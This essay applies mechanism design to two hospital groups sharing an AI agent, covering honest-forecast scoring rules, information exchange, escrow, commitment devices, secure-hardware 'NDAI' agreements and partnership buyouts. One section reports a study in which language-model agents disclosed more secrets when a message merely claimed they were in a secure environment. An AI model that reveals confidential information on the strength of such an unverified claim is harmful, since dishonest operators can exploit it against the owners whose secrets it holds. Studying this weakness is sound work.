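The squared and logarithmic rules are proper, but absolute error rewards Harbour for claiming certainty. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, describe two experts who gain or lose weight according to their absolute error. One is sure that an event will happen, and the other thinks it 49% likely but reports 0%. Their reports cancel out, even though their true beliefs together clearly favour the event.

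#### When the score is a weight

An agent with shifting weights already uses a form of logarithmic score, because multiplying an owner's weight by *r*, the probability that owner gave to the outcome, adds ln *r* to the logarithm of the weight. An owner who wanted only to maximize the expected logarithm of its weight would report its probabilities honestly.

Owners have no particular reason to care about the logarithm. Before the agent rescales the weights to add up to one, an honest report of 70% multiplies Harbour's weight by an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a claim of certainty multiplies it by an average of 0.70.

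Rescaling changes the incentive again. If Northfield says 50%, Harbour maximizes its average weight with these reports:

| Harbour's starting weight | Best report if it believes 70% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.7 | 65% |

An owner with little weight gambles because it has little to lose, while one with a lot of weight plays safe. The same formula describes betting markets, according to *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). Kelly bettors maximize the average logarithm of their wealth, and a correct bet multiplies it by their own probability divided by the market's. A small bettor can bet honestly because it hardly moves the market's probability, but with only two co-owners, each one's forecast is a large part of the market.

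Rescaling can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honesty. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) describes an expert who thinks an event is 50% likely while at least two others rule it out. Under a standard method that adjusts weights by squared error, the expert gains by reporting more than 50%. If the event happens, everyone else loses weight, so accuracy is worth more in that case.

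Their solution is to make the new weight a linear function of the expert's error:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η(own error − weighted average error)]

Here η sets how fast weights move. Suppose η is 0.5, the two weights start equal, errors are squared, and Northfield again says 50%. If Harbour believes a bad winter is 70% likely and says so, its weight becomes 0.52 after a bad winter and 0.47 after a mild one, so it expects an average of 0.505. If it claims to be certain of a bad winter, it expects 0.494. When Freeman and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, it performed almost as well as standard methods that don't encourage honesty.

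However, the linear rule isn't Pareto-optimal, so owners who switch to it give up some of the gains they expect from betting on their disagreements.

#### When the forecast also changes the order

The linear rule assumes that experts care only about their next weight, but Harbour also cares about this winter's order. Suppose the agent uses the multiplying rule, the weights are equal, and the agent doesn't show Northfield the forecast. Northfield thinks the two winters equally likely. If Harbour honestly says 70%, the agent orders 14,400 courses. If it says 100%, the agent orders 15,000, which is closer to the 16,800 that Harbour wants on average.

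If Harbour cares only about this winter, it should claim certainty. If it also cares about one later winter, in which the agent will know the facts and apply the new weights, its best report is 88%. With six or seven later winters, the incentive to exaggerate and the incentive to protect its weight cancel, and Harbour is roughly honest. With more, it understates its belief, and its best report falls towards 64%. Northfield can't rely on Harbour to be honest, because Harbour's best report depends on how many later winters it cares about.

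#### Deducting what the decision is worth

The owners could instead fix the weights and pay for forecasts separately. Suppose Northfield places an emergency order if Harbour puts the chance of a bad winter above 50%, and pays Harbour $100,000 minus $100,000 times the forecast's squared error. If Harbour believes the chance is 40%, reporting slightly more than 50% costs it only about $1,000 on average, so it will lie if the emergency order is worth more than that to its clinics.

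In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) proposed a *compensation rule* that deducts the decision's value to the expert from the expert's pay. If an emergency order is worth $30,000 to Harbour, then whenever Northfield places one, it deducts $30,000 from Harbour's pay. Harbour then gains nothing by influencing the decision and does best by reporting honestly.

Northfield has to know that figure. If it can only place each of Harbour's possible benefits within a $5,000 range, and always deducts the midpoint, Harbour can gain up to $5,000 by lying. Boutilier showed that the temptation to lie is greatest when the forecast is close to the point where the decision changes. At that point Northfield barely prefers one decision to the other, so a lie does Northfield little harm.

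Harbour might still refuse to forecast if it expects an emergency order anyway. To guarantee that Harbour participates, Northfield must pay it enough to leave it at least as well off as it would be under Harbour's favourite decision. Northfield can afford this only if Harbour has much less at stake than Northfield does.

### Decisions whose alternatives nobody sees

The agent's order doesn't affect whether the winter is mild or bad, so Northfield can work out afterwards how good any order would have been. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score for this situation, based on the value of the recommended action given the actual outcome, whether or not anyone took that action.

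When the agent chooses one supplier, nobody learns how the rejected one would have performed. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that experts can then gain by steering the decision. Suppose supplier A makes half its deliveries on time and supplier B makes none. Under one standard version of the squared rule, Harbour expects to score 0.5 for an honest forecast about A and 1 for predicting that B will fail, so it can expect a higher score if it recommends B.

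One remedy is for the agent to choose at random. It could pick the supplier that looks better with 95% probability and the other with 5%, then divide Harbour's score by the probability of the choice it made. When the agent picks the less promising supplier, Harbour's score for that forecast is multiplied by 20, so Harbour has reason to be honest about both. Chen, Kash and Ruberry found that strictly rewarding honesty about every option requires giving each one some chance of being chosen. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes choose a supplier it expects to be worse.

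#### A share in the result

The decision maker doesn't need to choose at random if the expert only has to recommend one action and predict how well it will turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every scoring rule that keeps such an expert honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

For example, Northfield could sell Harbour up to 10% of the value of a supply contract. The price of each additional share starts at zero and rises steadily to what a share would be worth if the contract were worth $100,000. If Harbour thinks its recommended supplier will make the contract worth $60,000, it buys 6%, paying $1,800 for a stake it values at $3,600, a gain of $1,800. If it recommended a supplier it expected to make the contract worth only $40,000, it would buy 4% and gain only $800. Harbour therefore wants to recommend the best supplier,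 and the size of its purchase shows how much it expects the contract to be worth.

Northfield can't use such a rule to reward honesty about anything else, such as the risk of a disastrous shortage. It also shouldn't let Harbour profit if the contract fails, as a short seller profits when a share price falls. A co-owner who hopes to buy the other out may benefit from bad results too, because they would lower the price of the other's stake.

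When Alice and Bob choose between their two projects, Bob's weight is already a share in the result, so he wants the agent to choose the right project. Weight over the antibiotic order instead gives Harbour more of what it wants, so Harbour would also need to bear some of Northfield's losses. If it bore a quarter of them, its ideal order would be 3,200 above Northfield's instead of 4,000.

When several experts hold shares, one whose evidence doesn't affect the decision can earn as much as one whose evidence changes it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's number of shares according to how much the decision maker would have paid in advance for their information.

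#### Choosing what to forecast and how to check it

An honest forecast can still leave out information that matters to the decision. In an example from *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), one option has a 25% chance of a minor failure and a 5% chance of a major one. The other has a 5% chance of a minor failure and a 20% chance of a major one. An expert asked only for the chance of failure would report 30% and 25%, which makes the second option look safer. The groups should therefore agree on the list of outcomes before they agree on the score.

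Northfield may also have only imperfect evidence of what happened. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) studies how to pay experts in this situation if the employer can't fine them. Suppose admissions are high in 80% of bad winters and 20% of mild ones. Northfield would have to make the gap between its two payments about 1.7 times as large to give Harbour the same incentive as a score based on the true winter.

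### Claims that nobody can check

If Northfield can never check a report, it can still pay Harbour according to what Harbour reports. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) adds such payments to the standard model of cheap talk. In this setting, Northfield can commit to what it will pay for each report but not to how it will use the reports.

There is always a list of payments that makes Harbour completely honest. Harbour wants larger orders, so the list has to pay most for news of a mild winter, which leads to a small order. The cheapest such list pays 2*b*(1 − θ), where *b* is the bias and θ is again Northfield's ideal order on a scale from 0 to 1. At a bias of 0.2, with each unit of loss worth $1 million, Northfield pays between nothing and $400,000, or $200,000 on average. If it guessed instead, it would lose only $83,000 on average.

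Krishna and Morgan proved that paying for complete honesty is never the best policy, even when the bias is small. If Northfield pays for exact reports near the top of the range, it must also pay more for all the lower ones. Accepting vague reports at the top is better because it loses little accuracy and saves money on every lower report.

At a bias of 0.2, the best contract pays only for reports below about 12,400, with payments between $7,000 and $102,000. Above that level, Harbour says only that the figure is higher, and Northfield orders about 16,200. Northfield loses an average of $50,000, including payments, compared with $61,000 if it relied on unpaid talk and $40,000 if it let Harbour decide.

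These payments have to be in money or in control over a different decision. If Northfield rewarded Harbour with weight over the antibiotic order, it would give the most weight after news of a mild winter. Harbour would then use that weight to raise the order just when Northfield wants it small.

#### Comparing reports

A third informed owner would give Northfield another way to check reports. Suppose a chain of clinics joins, and the chain and Harbour each run a test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If Harbour's test points to a bad winter and the clinics report honestly, there is a 68% chance that they will report a bad winter too. A reward for matching reports therefore encourages Harbour to be honest. But both could also earn the reward every time by always reporting a bad winter, whatever their tests showed.

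*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a reward that avoids this problem. It compares two language models' answers over many questions. With two possible answers, the reward depends on how often both answer "bad" times how often both answer "mild", minus the product of the frequencies of the two kinds of disagreement. In the example, honest reports give 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If either side always gives the same answer, the result is zero. A side that always swapped the two answers would get the same reward as an honest one, so Northfield would still need an occasional outside check.

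This method requires many similar questions, so weekly regional forecasts would suit it better than one forecast a year. It also assumes that the reporters care only about the reward. If Harbour and the clinics both want larger orders, they could agree to exaggerate certain reports.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes penalties that encourage contributors of whole datasets to submit their real data. The method needs at least three contributors, so Northfield and Harbour couldn't use it on their own.

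### Language models that serve several parties

Parties who share a language model can misreport the data they will contribute, the facts they know or the behaviour they want. Several recent mechanisms are designed to prevent this without monetary payments.

In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), parties collect and exchange data. If the mechanism can enforce the amounts it assigns, each party does best by honestly reporting how much it is willing to collect, provided the others do too. But if parties can collect extra data later, one of them can gain by understating its willingness, because the others then collect more to compensate and that party benefits from their data as well as its own.

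*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) comes closer to using influence as the reward. Its sources want a language model to include them in a summary, and the mechanism scores the positions they take on many claims. Honesty is each source's best strategy if its chance of inclusion rises linearly with its score. A sharp cut-off score for inclusion also discourages substantial dishonesty, but only if there are many claims. As with the linear weight rule, these results apply to sources that only want to be included, not to an owner like Harbour that also cares what people do after reading the summary.

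*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) deals with preferences about how a model should behave and looks for *strategyproof* procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report. One is *random dictatorship*, which picks a party at random and follows its reported wishes. A party gains nothing by misreporting because its report matters only when it is picked.

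The hospital groups could trade the probability of being picked just as they would trade weight, but they would lose the benefit of compromise. If the agent knew the laboratory results and followed each group half the time, each group would suffer an average harm of 8. That is no better than they would do under equal weights without the results, and twice the harm they would suffer if the agent knew the results and compromised.

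Another strategyproof procedure is to vote on each issue separately. When two owners vote on a yes-or-no question, only two rules keep them honest and follow their wishes when they agree. Either one owner decides, which gives it authority over that domain, or a default stands unless both vote to change it, which gives each a veto. As long as an owner's view on one issue doesn't depend on how other issues are decided, it has no reason to misstate its wishes under either rule, although it may still misreport facts to influence the other owner's vote.

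## Ordering the exchange so that neither side is cheated

Even if Harbour's records are genuine and the groups have agreed on terms, one group may have to act first. Northfield can't give the results back once its staff have read them, but it can usually get back any weight it has handed over, because whoever runs the agent can change the number again.

This seems to favour transferring control first, but the groups also have to settle who can reverse the transfer. If Northfield can take the weight back when Harbour stays silent, it can also take it back after Harbour has disclosed.

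### Arrow's disclosure paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why information is hard to sell. Buyers don't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. The problem disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over how the information is used. Arrow thought the law could provide only partial protection, because copying costs little, employees change jobs, and using information productively reveals some of it.

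Buyers who can't inspect information may offer the average value of similar past information. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how this can ruin a market. Sellers whose information is better than average leave, so the average falls and buyers offer even less.

### Who can cheat in each order

Suppose again that disclosure would expose a commercial secret, which Harbour counts as 5 units of harm. The groups agree that Harbour will disclose its results and that Northfield's weight will fall from 0.5 to 0.4 for this winter's order. The table includes the harm from exposing the secret.

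| What happens | Harm to Northfield | Harm to Harbour |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 8 | 8 |
| Both keep their promises | 5.76 | 7.56 |
| Harbour discloses, Northfield keeps its weight | 4 | 9 |
| Northfield gives up weight, Harbour stays silent | 9.76 | 6.56 |

If Harbour discloses first, Northfield does better by breaking its promise, and Harbour is left worse off than with no deal. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. After he revealed his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for his reward, and he waited forty years for it.

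If Northfield gives up weight first, Harbour does better by staying silent. Disclosing the results would improve the order by 4 units for Harbour whatever the weights are, so Harbour would still disclose if the secret were worth less than 4 to it. But in that case it would gain from disclosing even without extra weight. Harbour therefore has a reason to cheat in exactly the cases where it needs extra weight to make disclosure worthwhile.

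The prospect of further deals can give both groups a reason to keep their promises. Suppose they could make the same exchange every winter, and that cheating would end it. If Harbour discloses first, Northfield saves 1.76 by cheating once but loses 2.24 in each later winter, so it should keep its promise if there is always at least a 44% chance of a deal the next winter. If Northfield moves first, Harbour saves 1 by cheating but loses only 0.44 in each later winter, so the chance has to be at least 69% for Harbour to keep its promise.

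### Escrow and penalties

For a single deal, the groups could use *escrow*, in which a neutral party holds what each side has promised:

1. Harbour gives the neutral party its records, and Northfield gives it sole power to change the agent's weights.
2. The neutral party checks the records against an agreed description, such as the test method and the number of samples.
3. If they match, it releases the records and changes the weight at the same time. If they don't, it deletes its copy of the records and leaves the weight alone.

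Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, found that a seller facing this kind of problem can get only part of her information's value on her own, but can get the maximum with a third party's help. However, the third party would learn Harbour's secret and might sell it.

Penalties don't require anyone to hold the records. Northfield could pay a deposit that it loses if it fails to lower its weight after Harbour discloses. The deposit must be worth more than Northfield's gain from cheating divided by the chance that an arbiter will enforce the penalty. If enforcement is certain, slightly more than 1.76 is enough. If the arbiter penalizes only half of all breaches, the deposit must exceed 3.52.

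Penalties work better when Harbour discloses first. An arbiter can read the agent's settings and see whether Northfield's weight is 0.4, but may never discover that Harbour held back a few inconvenient samples. Misuse of the secret is also hard to penalize because, as Stephenson and colleagues point out, the secret's owner would have to monitor every possible use of it.

### Releasing the results in stages

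Harbour could instead release its results in batches, with Northfield giving up a little weight after each one. If either group cheats, the other loses only one instalment. Hörner and Skrzypacz found that gradual exchange reduces the problem, and that a seller may do best to give away some information before charging for the rest.

The free part can also show that the rest is worth buying. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), a seller reveals part of an idea, which the buyer could steal, and is paid for the part still hidden. *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) finds that an inventor with little money can expect a sizeable share of the value even after revealing the whole invention before any agreement. The buyer may, for instance, pay the inventor not to reveal it to competitors. Harbour has no such leverage if Northfield doesn't mind who else knows about the coming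 winter.

Staged release works only if Harbour can divide its evidence, as Hörner and Skrzypacz assumed in a 2010 draft of their paper. Even then, the pieces may differ in value. Suppose each laboratory sample points to the right winter 80% of the time. The first sample provides 36% of the benefit of knowing for certain, and the second adds only 17%. If Northfield gives up the same weight for each sample, it will be tempted to stop early.

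Whoever is due to hand over the last instalment has no further instalment to lose by refusing. If the other side foresees this, it may withhold the last batch, and the same reasoning can undermine the batch before it. The groups should make the last instalment very small or back it with a deposit.

Selling in stages can also exploit a buyer who disagrees with the seller about the odds. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, describe a manager who is 90% sure of the right choice about whether to update a firewall. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the manager would pay at most 0.1 to know for certain. The seller thinks the two answers are equally likely.

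The seller first offers a free test. If the manager's favoured answer is correct, the test confirms it eight times in nine. If the test does not confirm it, the manager is only 50% sure of it and so is willing to pay 0.5 for the full answer. The manager thinks there is a 20% chance of this happening, and so expects to pay 0.1 on average. The seller puts the chance at 56%, and so expects to receive 0.28.

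Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that this advantage disappears when the buyer and seller share a common prior. When they don't, a regulator whose belief lies between the buyer's and the seller's might ban free samples to protect the buyer. Northfield has the same reason to be careful if Harbour offers it a free first batch.

### Making the transfer depend on accuracy

The groups could also write the transfer into the agent's program before Harbour discloses anything. After the winter, the program would compare Harbour's forecast with actual admissions and lower Northfield's weight in later orders only if the forecast was right.

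Harbour bears the risk of an honest mistake, so it should ask for more weight. Suppose its forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the groups would otherwise have set Northfield's weight at 0.4 for later orders where the agent will know the facts. If the weight stays at 0.5 after a wrong forecast, it must fall to about 0.37 after a right one for Harbour to be equally well off on average. An all-or-nothing test also rewards exaggerated certainty, so the size of the transfer should depend on a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

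Under this arrangement, Harbour discloses its information months before it receives what it is due in return. Northfield must not be able to retrain the agent or shut it down in the meantime. Northfield also should not be the only party supplying the admissions figures, since it could alter them to make the forecast look wrong.

### Conditional disclosure

The payoffs in the table of possible outcomes form a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each group does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer an honest exchange to no deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied a way out in which neither side has to move first:

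1. Each party learns its private information.
2. At the same time as the others, each party submits a *commitment device*, which is a binding rule that can depend on the other parties' devices.
3. The devices determine who discloses information to whom, and then what each party does.

Northfield and Harbour could each submit a device that acts only if the other group has submitted its agreed device. Northfield's device would lower Northfield's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, and Harbour's would disclose the results. A group that submitted anything else would end up with no deal and a harm of 8, so neither gains by changing its device.

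DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that devices like these can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it. This includes every outcome that is Pareto-optimal given the true facts. The outcome doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because the parties can verify what the others disclose, so the result avoids the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found in bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

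#### Why simply being able to disclose is not enough

In one of their examples, two countries dispute some territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army or which of two places is its weak point. If the second lets inspectors in to prove its strength, they will also find the weak point, and the first country can then attack there. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and the two go to war even though both would prefer a settlement. With commitment devices, the strong country can agree to admit inspectors on the condition that the first country commits to dividing the territory fairly and not attacking.

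#### From abstract devices to programs

A program that cooperates only with one exact counterpart would reject a different program that behaves the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed programs that simulate each other and cooperate if the other would. To stop the simulations from running forever, each program occasionally cooperates without simulating the other. A shared random signal makes the programs do this together.

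Someone could exploit those unchecked moves, but if the programs skip the check 1% of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

#### What the result assumes

The parties need a common prior, disclosures they can't fake, and devices they can't override. They must also be able to read one another's programs without reading the private information inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of AI agents in a secure box, where the copies could inspect each other's code. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything another agent's device had refused to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for this.

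The theorem also requires each party to benefit given what it already knows. Once Harbour has run its tests, it wants a deal only if the winter will be bad, so the groups would have to commit to their devices beforehand. The theorem does not determine which of the mutually acceptable weights they should choose.

### Inspecting information in secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's data hidden even from the computer's operator. It can produce an *attestation*, cryptographic evidence of which program is running. According to the Linux Foundation's material on confidential computing, a separate service can withhold the keys to encrypted data until the attestation matches an approved program.

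An AI agent in such an environment can inspect information and then forget it. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market in which AI buyers read passages from 725 research papers, bought the useful ones and erased the rest. Letting them inspect passages before buying led to better answers. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the idea by letting the inspecting model buy further information before it decides.

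#### How an NDAI agreement works

Stephenson and colleagues adapted this idea to inventions. Their term *NDAI* combines AI with NDA, the usual abbreviation for a non-disclosure agreement. The procedure works like this:

1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the secure environment. The investor's agent has a fixed budget.
2. The inventor's agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent.
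3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
5. If either refuses, the program deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it. In the model, an unprotected inventor would reveal nothing and settle for $4 million. In the secure environment, the inventor reveals everything and the agents split the extra $6 million equally, so the investor pays $7 million for something worth $10 million.

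The agents can make mistakes. If the inventor is due 60% of the value, the investor expects a profit as long as pricing errors stay below 40% of the value of the best possible invention. Capping the agent's budget raises this limit to 60%. But the inventor's agent rejects every offer that is too low, so half of the deals fail if offers are as likely to be too low as too high.

The hardware may fail too. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets by observing a chip's timing or memory use. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret among five hardware providers so that at least three would have to conspire to steal it. They estimate that this could protect a secret worth about $1 billion, assuming a 4.4% chance of detection and a loss of $7.5 billion for each provider caught. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the nations in Critch's example could have much more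 at stake.

Cryptography offers alternatives that don't depend on trusted hardware. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, Harbour could prove one fact about its records without revealing anything else, but Northfield would have to know which fact to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and finds out that it has bought an elephant. With *multi-party computation*, several computers can work on a secret that none of them holds in full, but the groups would have to trust that not enough of the computers' operators would collude to reconstruct it.

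#### How AI agents responded to the protection

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether AI agents would disclose as much as the theory predicts. They had 10 language models answer an investor's questions about an invention in 2,000 trials. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the inventor's agent knew | Average disclosure |
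|---|---|
| It was not in a secure environment | 0.303 |
| A message claimed that it was | 0.445 |
| The message claimed so, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| The message claimed so, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All the models disclosed less after a failed check, but they differed in how they responded to a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. Harbour should worry most about the effect of the unsupported message, because a dishonest operator could make the same claim. The attestations were simulated, and newer models may handle them better.

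Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried the method in the board game Diplomacy. They expected protected negotiations to produce more alliances, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones.

#### Why Northfield's agent should not see the forecast

An NDAI agreement needs changes before two co-owners can use it. Without the results, the agent orders 14,000 courses, which is Northfield's ideal order in a bad winter. Northfield's inspecting agent will therefore refuse the deal if it sees that a bad winter is coming, and accept only if the winter will be mild. If Harbour has seen the results, it wants the opposite, so the two will never agree.

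The inventor and investor avoid this problem because a deal always makes the invention more valuable. The hospital groups should instead agree on the weight before the tests and let the inspecting agent check only the quality of the records. The program could then change the weight and pass the results directly to the shared agent.

Northfield's staff would never need to see the records, and the program could delete them after one order. Schlegel and Sun suggest this kind of one-time use when an owner fears that others will later use its information against it. As with delegation, the order itself could still reveal Harbour's forecast.

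### After the deal

The groups can sometimes change the terms later without cheating either side. Once the agent has the results, restoring equal weights would reduce Northfield's harm by 1.76 and increase Harbour's by 1.44. If the groups can value harm in money, Northfield could buy the weight back at a price between the values of those two amounts, and both would gain. But Harbour needs protection from coercion, such as Northfield threatening to shut down the agent unless Harbour returns the weight for nothing. The groups could require that both consent to any change and that neither can shut down the agent alone.

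Copies are harder to control. If the agent has been trained on Harbour's records, deleting them doesn't remove what it learned, and an owner who copies the agent takes that knowledge too. Northfield, in turn, may worry that Harbour will sell the same results to a competitor. Schlegel and Sun suggest making the seller forget the information as well, but Harbour needs its results to treat patients. A contract could limit resale instead, provided Northfield could detect a breach.

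An owner may also refuse to honour a bet it has lost. Critch and Russell suggested that openly including bets in a contract could make negotiations more successful, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets were settled. Suppose Alice and Bob's cake is green and their robot is about to give it all to Bob. If Alice can stop the robot and insist on half, she gains 20, so she will honour the bet only if she would lose more than 20 by breaking it.

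They could instead always split the cake and each put $15 into escrow before looking at its colour, so that the loser would have nothing left to hand over. Escrow is harder to use for an agent's shifting weights, because an owner's losses can build up over years. The owners would need a program that neither could stop alone, or deposits large enough to cover the most an owner could gain by leaving.

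### What each arrangement must be able to enforce

| Arrangement | What the groups must be able to enforce |
|---|---|
| Harbour discloses first | Northfield lowers its weight by a fixed date and can't retrain the agent or shut it down first; its deposit exceeds its gain from cheating, allowing for imperfect enforcement |
| Northfield gives up weight first | Harbour delivers complete records before the next order; the weight returns automatically if it doesn't, but Northfield can't take it back after disclosure |
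| Escrow | The neutral party can verify the records, keeps them secret, and is the only one able to change the weight |
| Staged release | Harbour can prove that each batch is genuine; each payment matches the value of its batch; a deposit covers the last one |
| Transfer after an accurate forecast | Neither group can alter the forecast, the outcome data or the rule that changes the weight |
| Conditional disclosure | Both devices are binding and readable; disclosures are verifiable; the groups commit before the tests |
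| Sealed computation | The hardware runs the approved program and deletes the records on schedule; the inspecting agent checks their quality without seeing the forecast |

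## Buying out a co-owner entirely

If Northfield and Harbour can't enforce any of these arrangements, or can't agree on how to share control, one can buy the other out. A buyout is the extreme case of trading decision rights, in which the seller's weight falls to zero. Even Harbour's full results were worth only part of Northfield's weight, so a group that gives up all its control will want money, not just information.

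The groups then have to find out which of them values the agent more and agree on a price. Suppose each group values the whole agent at between $0 and $10 million, with every value in that range equally likely, and knows only its own value. These are called *private values*. A group's *share* is the fraction of the agent's value that it can count on if nothing changes, so a half share is worth $4 million to a group that values the whole agent at $8 million. A procedure is *efficient* if the group that values the agent more always gets it.

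### When one group owns the whole agent

Suppose first that Northfield owns the agent outright and Harbour wants to buy it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no sale procedure can be efficient if it is also voluntary, makes honesty each side's best policy and needs no outside money. This holds whenever the ranges of values that the two sides might place on the agent overlap and have no gaps.

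Northfield gains by overstating its value and Harbour by understating its own. Say the agent is worth $4 million to Northfield and $8 million to Harbour. A broker could give both groups no reason to misreport by charging Harbour $4 million and paying Northfield $8 million, because neither group's report would then affect its own price. But someone would have to supply the $4 million difference. Over all possible values, the subsidy would average $1.67 million, which is as much as the two groups gain from trading on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other efficient procedure needs a smaller average subsidy.

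Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes the sale only if Harbour values the agent at least $2.5 million more than Northfield does. The groups can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if Harbour's is higher. Northfield does best by asking for two thirds of its value plus $2.5 million, and Harbour by offering two thirds of its value plus $0.83 million. If Northfield values the agent at $4 million and Harbour values it at $8 million, Northfield asks for $5.17 million, Harbour offers $6.17 million, and they trade at $5.67 million. If Harbour's value is $6 million instead, it offers $4.83 million and the sale fails. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, so the groups still obtain 84% of the possible benefit.

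The impossibility result has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave one in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Their impossibility result assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is. Garratt and Pycia dropped that assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) and found that efficient trade is sometimes possible. In a later version, they concluded that enough risk aversion can make it possible.

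### Why shared ownership makes a sale easier

Northfield and Harbour already own the agent together, which helps. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, proved that owners with private values can separate efficiently if no one's share is too large. Suppose there are *n* owners, owner *i* holds a share *r*ᵢ, and all values in the range are equally likely. An efficient, voluntary procedure with no outside money exists if and only if

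Σ *r*ᵢ^(*n*/(*n* − 1)) ≤ *n*/(*n* + 1)

With two owners, the squares of their shares must add up to no more than 2/3, so each owner must hold between about 21% and 79%. The sum is 1/2 for equal shares, which meets the condition, and 1 for sole ownership, which does not. More owners make the condition easier to meet. It holds for 58% of all possible divisions with two owners and 93% with four. The limits change for other distributions of values, but as long as the owners' values are independent and come from the same distribution, equal shares always meet the condition and sole ownership always fails it.

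A co-owner may end up either buying or selling, whereas a sole owner can only sell and so always has a reason to overstate what the agent is worth to it. If Northfield owns half the agent and values the whole at $5 million, it is as likely to buy as to sell. Overstating that value would bring in more if it sold but cost more if it bought, and the two effects cancel. The procedure therefore doesn't need to pay Northfield to be honest. Owners with very high or very low values do have a reason to misreport, but they also gain the most from separating, so they are easy to persuade to take part.

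#### The bidding game

Cramton and colleagues also designed a game that achieves the efficient result whenever one is possible. For two equal owners it works like this:

1. Each group submits a sealed bid.
2. Each pays its own bid and receives the other's.
3. The higher bidder takes the whole agent.

A higher bid makes winning more likely, but a group pays its bid even if it loses. The bid that balances the two is *v*²/2, where *v* is the agent's value to the group in units of $10 million. If the agent is worth 0.8 to Northfield and 0.4 to Harbour, they bid 0.32 and 0.08, so Northfield takes the agent and pays Harbour the difference, 0.24. After the payment, Northfield is left with 0.56, compared with 0.40 for its original half share. Harbour has 0.24, compared with 0.20 for its half share.

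The loser doesn't always do so well. If the values are 0.50 and 0.49, the bids are 0.125 and 0.120, and the loser sells a half share that it values at $2.45 million for about $50,000. Before the bids were opened, that group expected to gain about $417,000, so it was right to take part. Like Myerson and Satterthwaite, Cramton and colleagues require only that each owner expects to gain when it knows just its own value. An owner may regret taking part once it learns the other's value, so the groups must commit to the result before anyone opens the bids.

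In a simpler and less harsh auction, the higher bidder takes the agent and pays the other group half the average of the two bids. Each group's best bid is 1/6 plus two thirds of the value it places on the agent. The table compares the two procedures by each group's gain relative to its half share.

| Values | Procedure | Winner pays loser | Winner's gain | Loser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | Bidding game | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
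| 0.8 and 0.4 | Simple auction | 0.283 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 and 0.49 | Bidding game | 0.005 | 0.245 | −0.240 |
| 0.50 and 0.49 | Simple auction | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The simple auction can also leave a loser with regrets, for instance when both values are close to 1, but the losses are much smaller. It suits equal owners whatever the distribution of their values, but it treats everyone as an equal owner, so someone with a large share may refuse to take part. With two owners and uniformly distributed values, it fails once either owns more than 57.7%.

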